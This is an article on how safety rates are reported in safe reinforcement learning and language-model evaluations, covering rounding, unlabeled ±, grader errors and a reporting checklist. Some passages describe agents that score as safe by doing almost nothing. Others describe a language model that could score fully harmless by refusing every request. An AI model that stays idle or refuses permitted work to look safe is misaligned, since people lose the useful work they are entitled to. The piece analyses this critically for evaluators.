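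The paper averages its results over the last 50 training episodes, with five runs per method. Each run lasted 20 million timesteps, so if an episode has 1,000 timesteps, the last 50 episodes are the final 0.25% of training. The table therefore doesn't cover violations earlier in training. It doesn't describe a fixed policy either, because the algorithms were still learning. The paper is about the safety of the policy that someone would deploy, and the last training episodes are a reasonable substitute for that policy, but testing the finished policy on new episodes would be more direct.

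These are the results for four of the methods on two tasks. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot earns reward for driving around a circle and has to stay within boundaries. In Hopper Velocity, a hopping robot has to stay below a speed limit.

| Task and method | Safety probability | Safe reward | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle, SB-TRPO | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 7.5 ± 1.5 | 0.28 ± 0.66 |
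| Car Circle, CPO | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.76 | 0.98 ± 6.63 |
| Car Circle, C-TRPO | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.5 | 3.9 ± 7.4 |
| Car Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 ± 0.26 | 11 ± 4 | 18 ± 33 |
| Hopper Velocity, SB-TRPO | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 860 ± 378 | 0.00028 ± 0.00208 |
| Hopper Velocity, CPO | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 880 ± 182 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hopper Velocity, C-TRPO | 1 ± 0 | 4.2 ± 1.7 | 0.0000078 ± 0.000078 |
| Hopper Velocity, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 72 ± 90 | 2.1 ± 2.6 |

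The safety probability is a strict measure. On a harder task, Car Goal, SB-TRPO had a safety probability of only 0.66 and an average cost of 18 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 timesteps and each unsafe timestep adds 1 to the cost, 98.2% of its timesteps were safe. A table that listed only the rate per timestep would make the same robot look much safer.

### Two entries of 0.99

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO and CPO both have a safety probability of 0.99. Before rounding, each value could have been anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, so between 0.5% and 1.5% of each method's episodes were unsafe. Either method could have had up to three times as many unsafe episodes as the other.

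According to the paper, the figure after the ± is the standard deviation across the five runs. Very few episodes could account for the difference between ± 0.01 and ± 0.03, so it is weak evidence that SB-TRPO is more consistent. Fifty episodes from each of five runs make 250, so a rate of 0.99 means that two or three were unsafe. Suppose each method had three unsafe episodes. If they occurred in three different runs, the runs' rates would be 98%, 98%, 98%, 100% and 100%, which gives 0.99 ± 0.01. If all three occurred in the same run, the rates would be 94% and four times 100%, which gives 0.99 ± 0.03.

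With five runs each and these standard deviations, a 95% interval for the difference between the methods extends about 3.7 percentage points in each direction. So the two entries are no evidence that either method is safer, and they don't show that the methods are equally safe.

The cost column casts doubt on the paper's description of the ±. CPO's cost on Car Circle is 0.98 ± 6.63, so the standard deviation is 6.8 times the average. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers is at most √5, or about 2.2, times their average, a maximum reached when four of them are zero. The ± must therefore include variation among more than five values.

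For n values the maximum ratio is √n. C-TRPO's cost on Hopper Velocity has a standard deviation ten times its average, which requires at least about 100 values. The table may combine 20 epochs from each of five runs, since the paper's training curves average over 20 epochs, but this is a guess. Until the calculation is clarified, readers shouldn't use the ± to calculate an interval across runs, including the 3.7 points above.

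The cost column also gives a rough idea of how bad the unsafe episodes were. If 1% of episodes were unsafe and each violation cost 1, unsafe episodes averaged 28 violations with SB-TRPO and 98 with CPO. Allowing for rounding, the average could be about 18 to 57 for SB-TRPO and 65 to 197 for CPO. But CPO's large standard deviation suggests most of its cost came from a few values, so one bad stretch could explain the difference.

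### Entries of 1.0 beside a positive cost

SB-TRPO has a safety probability of 1.0 ± 0.0 on Hopper Velocity, but its average cost is 0.00028. Costs are never negative, so a positive average means that at least one episode was unsafe and the safety probability was rounded up to 1.0. The same is true of C-TRPO, while CPO's cost of 0.0 is consistent with no violations.

If the table rounds to two significant figures, as it seems to in most entries, 1.0 can mean any safety probability of 99.5% or more, which allows up to one unsafe episode in 200. The cost column gives a tighter bound. If every violation has a cost of at least 1, each unsafe episode adds at least 1 to the total cost, so at most 0.028% of SB-TRPO's episodes were unsafe, and its safety probability was at least 99.97%.

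This reasoning depends on the scale of the costs. With 250 episodes and whole-number costs, the smallest possible positive average is 1/250 = 0.004, about 14 times the printed 0.00028. Either the average includes many more episodes, or some violations have a cost below 1, in which case the 99.97% no longer follows.

Authors can avoid the problem by printing 100% only when there were no violations. One violation in five million timesteps rounds to 100.00%, but "more than 99.99%" or "1 in 5,000,000" would be accurate.

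### Safety from doing little

The safety probabilities of SB-TRPO and CPO on Car Circle are almost the same, but SB-TRPO's safe reward is nearly eight times as high. Videos of the policies show that this is because SB-TRPO's robot drove around the circle inside the boundaries, while CPO's robot moved back and forth near the centre, where it rarely came close to a boundary. On another task, in which a robot has to swim forward, the robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO sometimes moved backwards or stayed still.

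C-TRPO's result on Hopper Velocity is more extreme. Its safety probability is 1, but its safe reward is only 4.2, compared with 860 for SB-TRPO, so it learned almost nothing about the task. Ranking by safety probability alone would tie it with methods that learned to hop.

*SB-TRPO* attributes this behaviour to how CPO handles violations of the cost limit. When the current policy breaks the limit and no small change would fix it, CPO ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as it can. This happens often when the limit is zero. In the paper's small example, the agent has to pass through a state where one action is harmful and another is safe. The best policy enters the state and chooses the safe action, but CPO learns to stay out of the state because that reduces the cost sooner.

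Each SB-TRPO update must achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction (75% in the main experiments) and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. CPO's problem depends on the task, though. On Hopper Velocity, CPO earned a reward of 880 with no recorded cost.

A small change to an algorithm can also produce an agent that is safe but does little. On the swimming task, the main version of SB-TRPO had a safety probability of 0.98 and a safe reward of 48. A variant that estimates the value of actions differently had a safety probability of 1.0 but a safe reward of only 0.67.

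A safety rate for CPO also means little without its cost limit. Each of the ten rival methods needs a limit, which the paper set to zero. Raising CPO's limit to 15 on Car Circle lowered the safety probability from 0.99 to 0.54 and increased the safe reward from 0.96 to 8.3.

The safe reward combines safety and reward in one number, which is a drawback when rewards can be negative. An unsafe episode with a reward of −2 counts as 0, which raises the average. In Point Goal, a task where a small robot has to reach a goal, CPO's average reward was −1.5 but its safe reward was −1.3, so its unsafe episodes improved the score. The paper prints negative values in red and bolds the best safety probability only among methods with a positive safe reward, so the bold figure is not always the highest in its column.

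A low reward can result from safety requirements rather than inaction. *MC-CPO* (2026) trained agents for a simulated tutoring system, with reward for keeping students engaged. An unconstrained agent earned 0.999 but committed violations in nearly every episode. The paper's constrained agent earned 0.600, which is about what theory predicts for the safe policy in that environment. Safety required giving up 40% of the reward there, whereas SB-TRPO's result on Car Circle shows that CPO could have earned far more at a similar level of safety. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know the reward of a good safe policy, or at least the rewards of an idle agent and an unconstrained one.

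*MC-CPO* also describes its violation rate as near zero "after initial transients". Anyone training such a system with real students would need to know how long this early period lasted and how many violations occurred during it.

### Zeros by design and the meanings of ±

A zero in a table can result from how the method works. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers for simulated systems such as a pendulum and a quadrotor, using a method that overrides an action whenever it predicts that the next state would break a limit. The paper compares this method with one that only penalizes unsafe actions. It reports the share of timesteps with an actual violation, and notes that the figure for its own method is 0.0 "by construction". That zero confirms that the software worked as designed, but it doesn't show what the agent learned.

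Another column, headed "Pred. Safety (%)", is even easier to misread. For both methods, it gives the share of timesteps in which the predicted next state was unsafe. For the paper's method, this is how often the override prevented a violation. No override intervened in the rival method, so the paper treats its figure as a violation rate. A reader who skipped the caption might compare prevented violations with real ones, or assume from the heading that higher is safer.

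The meaning of ± changes within the same paper. In the table that compares the two methods, it is the standard deviation of three run averages. In several other tables, it describes the variation between 100 test episodes of a single run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* instead reports standard errors over ten runs. These choices can make the same data look precise or imprecise. Suppose ten runs have an average safety rate of 99% per episode and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs:

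| What the ± stands for | Printed result |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation between single episodes | 0.99 ± 0.10 |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.99 ± 0.03 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval for the average | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

The standard deviation between runs shows how much a newly trained agent might differ from the average, while a confidence interval shows how precisely the experiment measured that average. Either is useful if labeled, and listing the result of every run avoids confusion between them.

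The option-shielding paper reports cumulative violations instead of a safety rate. One version of its method had 87% fewer violations than one rival method and 83% fewer than another. Each episode ends at its first violation, so the plotted totals also show how many episodes failed. A second version, which learned to predict danger before the main training began, had almost no violations. Its total harm also includes any violations that occurred while collecting data for this earlier stage.

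*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* is a better example to follow when writing a table. It reports the worst-case figures described earlier, defines a safe episode as one in which every state satisfies every constraint, and gives 95% intervals across ten runs.

### Shares of harmless responses from language models

Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, also report safety as a percentage. They send a model a set of test requests and calculate the share of its responses that are harmless. They publish the results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests.

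Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The executive summary describes the newer model's rate of harmless responses in single-request conversations as "slightly lower", mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Its results on election integrity were also slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

To judge how much "slightly lower" matters, a reader needs both rates and the number of responses behind them. Near 100%, a drop of a few tenths of a point could double the number of harmful responses. A larger number of responses narrows the margin of error. If 99% of 100 independent responses are harmless, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. With 1,000 responses, it runs from 98.2% to 99.5%.

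Responses may not be independent either. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 responses by sending each of 100 requests ten times. Some requests are harder to handle safely than others, so responses to the same request tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 1,000 responses carry as much information as about 180 independent ones. Requests that share a template can cause the same problem. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, warns that documents with a common author or related prompts may not be independent.

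Some tests come with counts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of a biology exercise from a later system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Of 16 participants in one scenario, 13 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. This measures what the model can do, not how often it responds safely, but readers can use the count to calculate an interval (57% to 93%).

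A language model could also score 100% on harmlessness by refusing every request, but none of its responses would be useful. A table that gives the rate of harmless responses therefore also needs to give the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. In tests of computer security tasks, it helped with harmless and dual-use requests more often than the other models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

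The rate also depends on which parts of the product the developer tests. Anthropic ran those security tests without the additional safeguards that it applies in production, so the results describe the model alone. Safeguards also make errors, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the filters on Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless uses.

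Readers can't tell whether "0%" means no failures or a few hidden by rounding unless the table gives the denominator and the rounding rule. Even an exact zero is weak evidence of safety if the test was small. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a banking agent built on a language model committed no security violations in 20 trials without an attack. For later tests, Singh set the agent's normal violation rate at 16.8%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, instead of zero.

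### When the grader makes mistakes

A simulator can check directly whether a robot broke a speed limit, but a *grader* has to judge whether a written response is harmful. The grader may be a person, another language model or a simpler program. When nearly all responses are safe, even a small grader error rate can greatly distort the result.

Suppose 0.2% of responses are unsafe. The grader catches 90% of the unsafe ones but wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. For 100,000 responses, the expected numbers are:

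| | Flagged as unsafe | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe responses | 499 | 99,301 | 99,800 |
| Total | 679 | 99,321 | 100,000 |

The reported unsafe rate is about 0.7%, more than three times the true rate. Of the 679 flags, 499 (73%) are false, because there are 499 safe responses for every unsafe one. A grader that never flagged a safe response but missed half of the unsafe ones would make the model look too safe, with a reported rate of 0.1%.

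Let v be the true unsafe rate, c the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and f the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then

reported rate = cv + f(1 − v)

v = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

In the example, the second formula gives (0.00679 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) = 0.002, or 0.2%, which is the correct rate. But the formula works only if researchers know f very precisely. If they estimated f from 1,000 safe responses and found five false flags, the 95% interval for f would be 0.21% to 1.17%. If they used 0.6% for f instead of 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.09%, and if they used 0.7%, it would be negative.

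Grader errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model produces half as many unsafe responses, 0.1%, and the grader makes errors at the same rates. The reported rates are then 0.68% and 0.59%. The true risk ratio is 2, but the reported ratio is 1.15. The difference in percentage points is much more accurate, at 0.09 instead of 0.10. If the grader is more likely to mistake one model's writing style for unsafe content, even the difference can be misleading.

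People can check all 679 flagged responses, which would reduce the count to the 180 that are really unsafe. Finding the 20 unsafe responses that the grader missed is harder, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses has an 82% chance of containing none of them. If the sample contains none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged responses could still be unsafe, which is more than the true rate for the whole set.

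Evaluating a grader requires reporting how many safe responses it wrongly flags, as well as how many unsafe responses it catches. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) makes a similar point about its model of AI audits, which calculates the chance that an auditor finds and reports a real fault. The model has no penalty for false reports, so an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything.

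Programming errors in a grader can be just as misleading. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined how five benchmarks scored two language models. Faults in the scoring of the TruthfulQA and ToxiGen benchmarks had produced plausible numbers before the researchers inspected the output for each model and benchmark. The paper recommends publishing a record of every such fault, including how the researchers found it and which results it affected. This was a single case study, so it doesn't show how often these faults occur.

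### A reporting checklist

Authors can use this list when preparing a table, and readers can use it to find what a table lacks.

1. Define a violation, and give the unit of the rate (timesteps, episodes, policies or responses).
2. Print the number of violations and the total number of units, for each run if possible.
3. Name the period that the rate covers: the whole of training, a stated part of it, or a test of a frozen policy. Count violations in any earlier data collection separately.
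4. Give the length of training, the length of an episode and the rule for ending one.
5. List the number of runs and the result of the worst run.
6. Label every ±, and describe how the interval was calculated and what it treats as one observation.
7. Reserve 100% for a count of zero. Add an upper limit for the violation rate, and mention if the design of the method makes a violation impossible.
8. Put the reward next to the safety rate, with the reward of an idle agent and an unconstrained one for comparison. For a language model, give the share of harmless requests that it refused.
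9. State the cost limit, and explain how the settings and the checkpoint were chosen.
10. If a grader judged the results, give both of its error rates and the number of cases behind them.

The sample row below uses the training results of method A from the earlier five-run example. The test results and rewards are also imaginary.

| Method | Violations in training | Safe timesteps in training | Worst run | Unsafe test episodes | Safe test episodes | Worst run | Average reward |
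|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 in 5,000,000 | 99.40% (98.96% to 99.84%) | 98.80% | 20 in 5,000 | 99.6% (99.4% to 99.8%) | 99.4% | 18.0 |

The caption would supply the rest:

*Five training runs of 1,000,000 timesteps each. A violation is a timestep with a cost of 1. Episodes last 1,000 timesteps and continue after a violation. The cost limit is 25 per episode. Each run's final policy completed 1,000 new test episodes without further learning. Brackets contain 95% t-intervals across the five runs. Rewards are averages per test episode; an idle agent earns 0 and an unconstrained agent earns 24.0. All settings were fixed before these runs began.*
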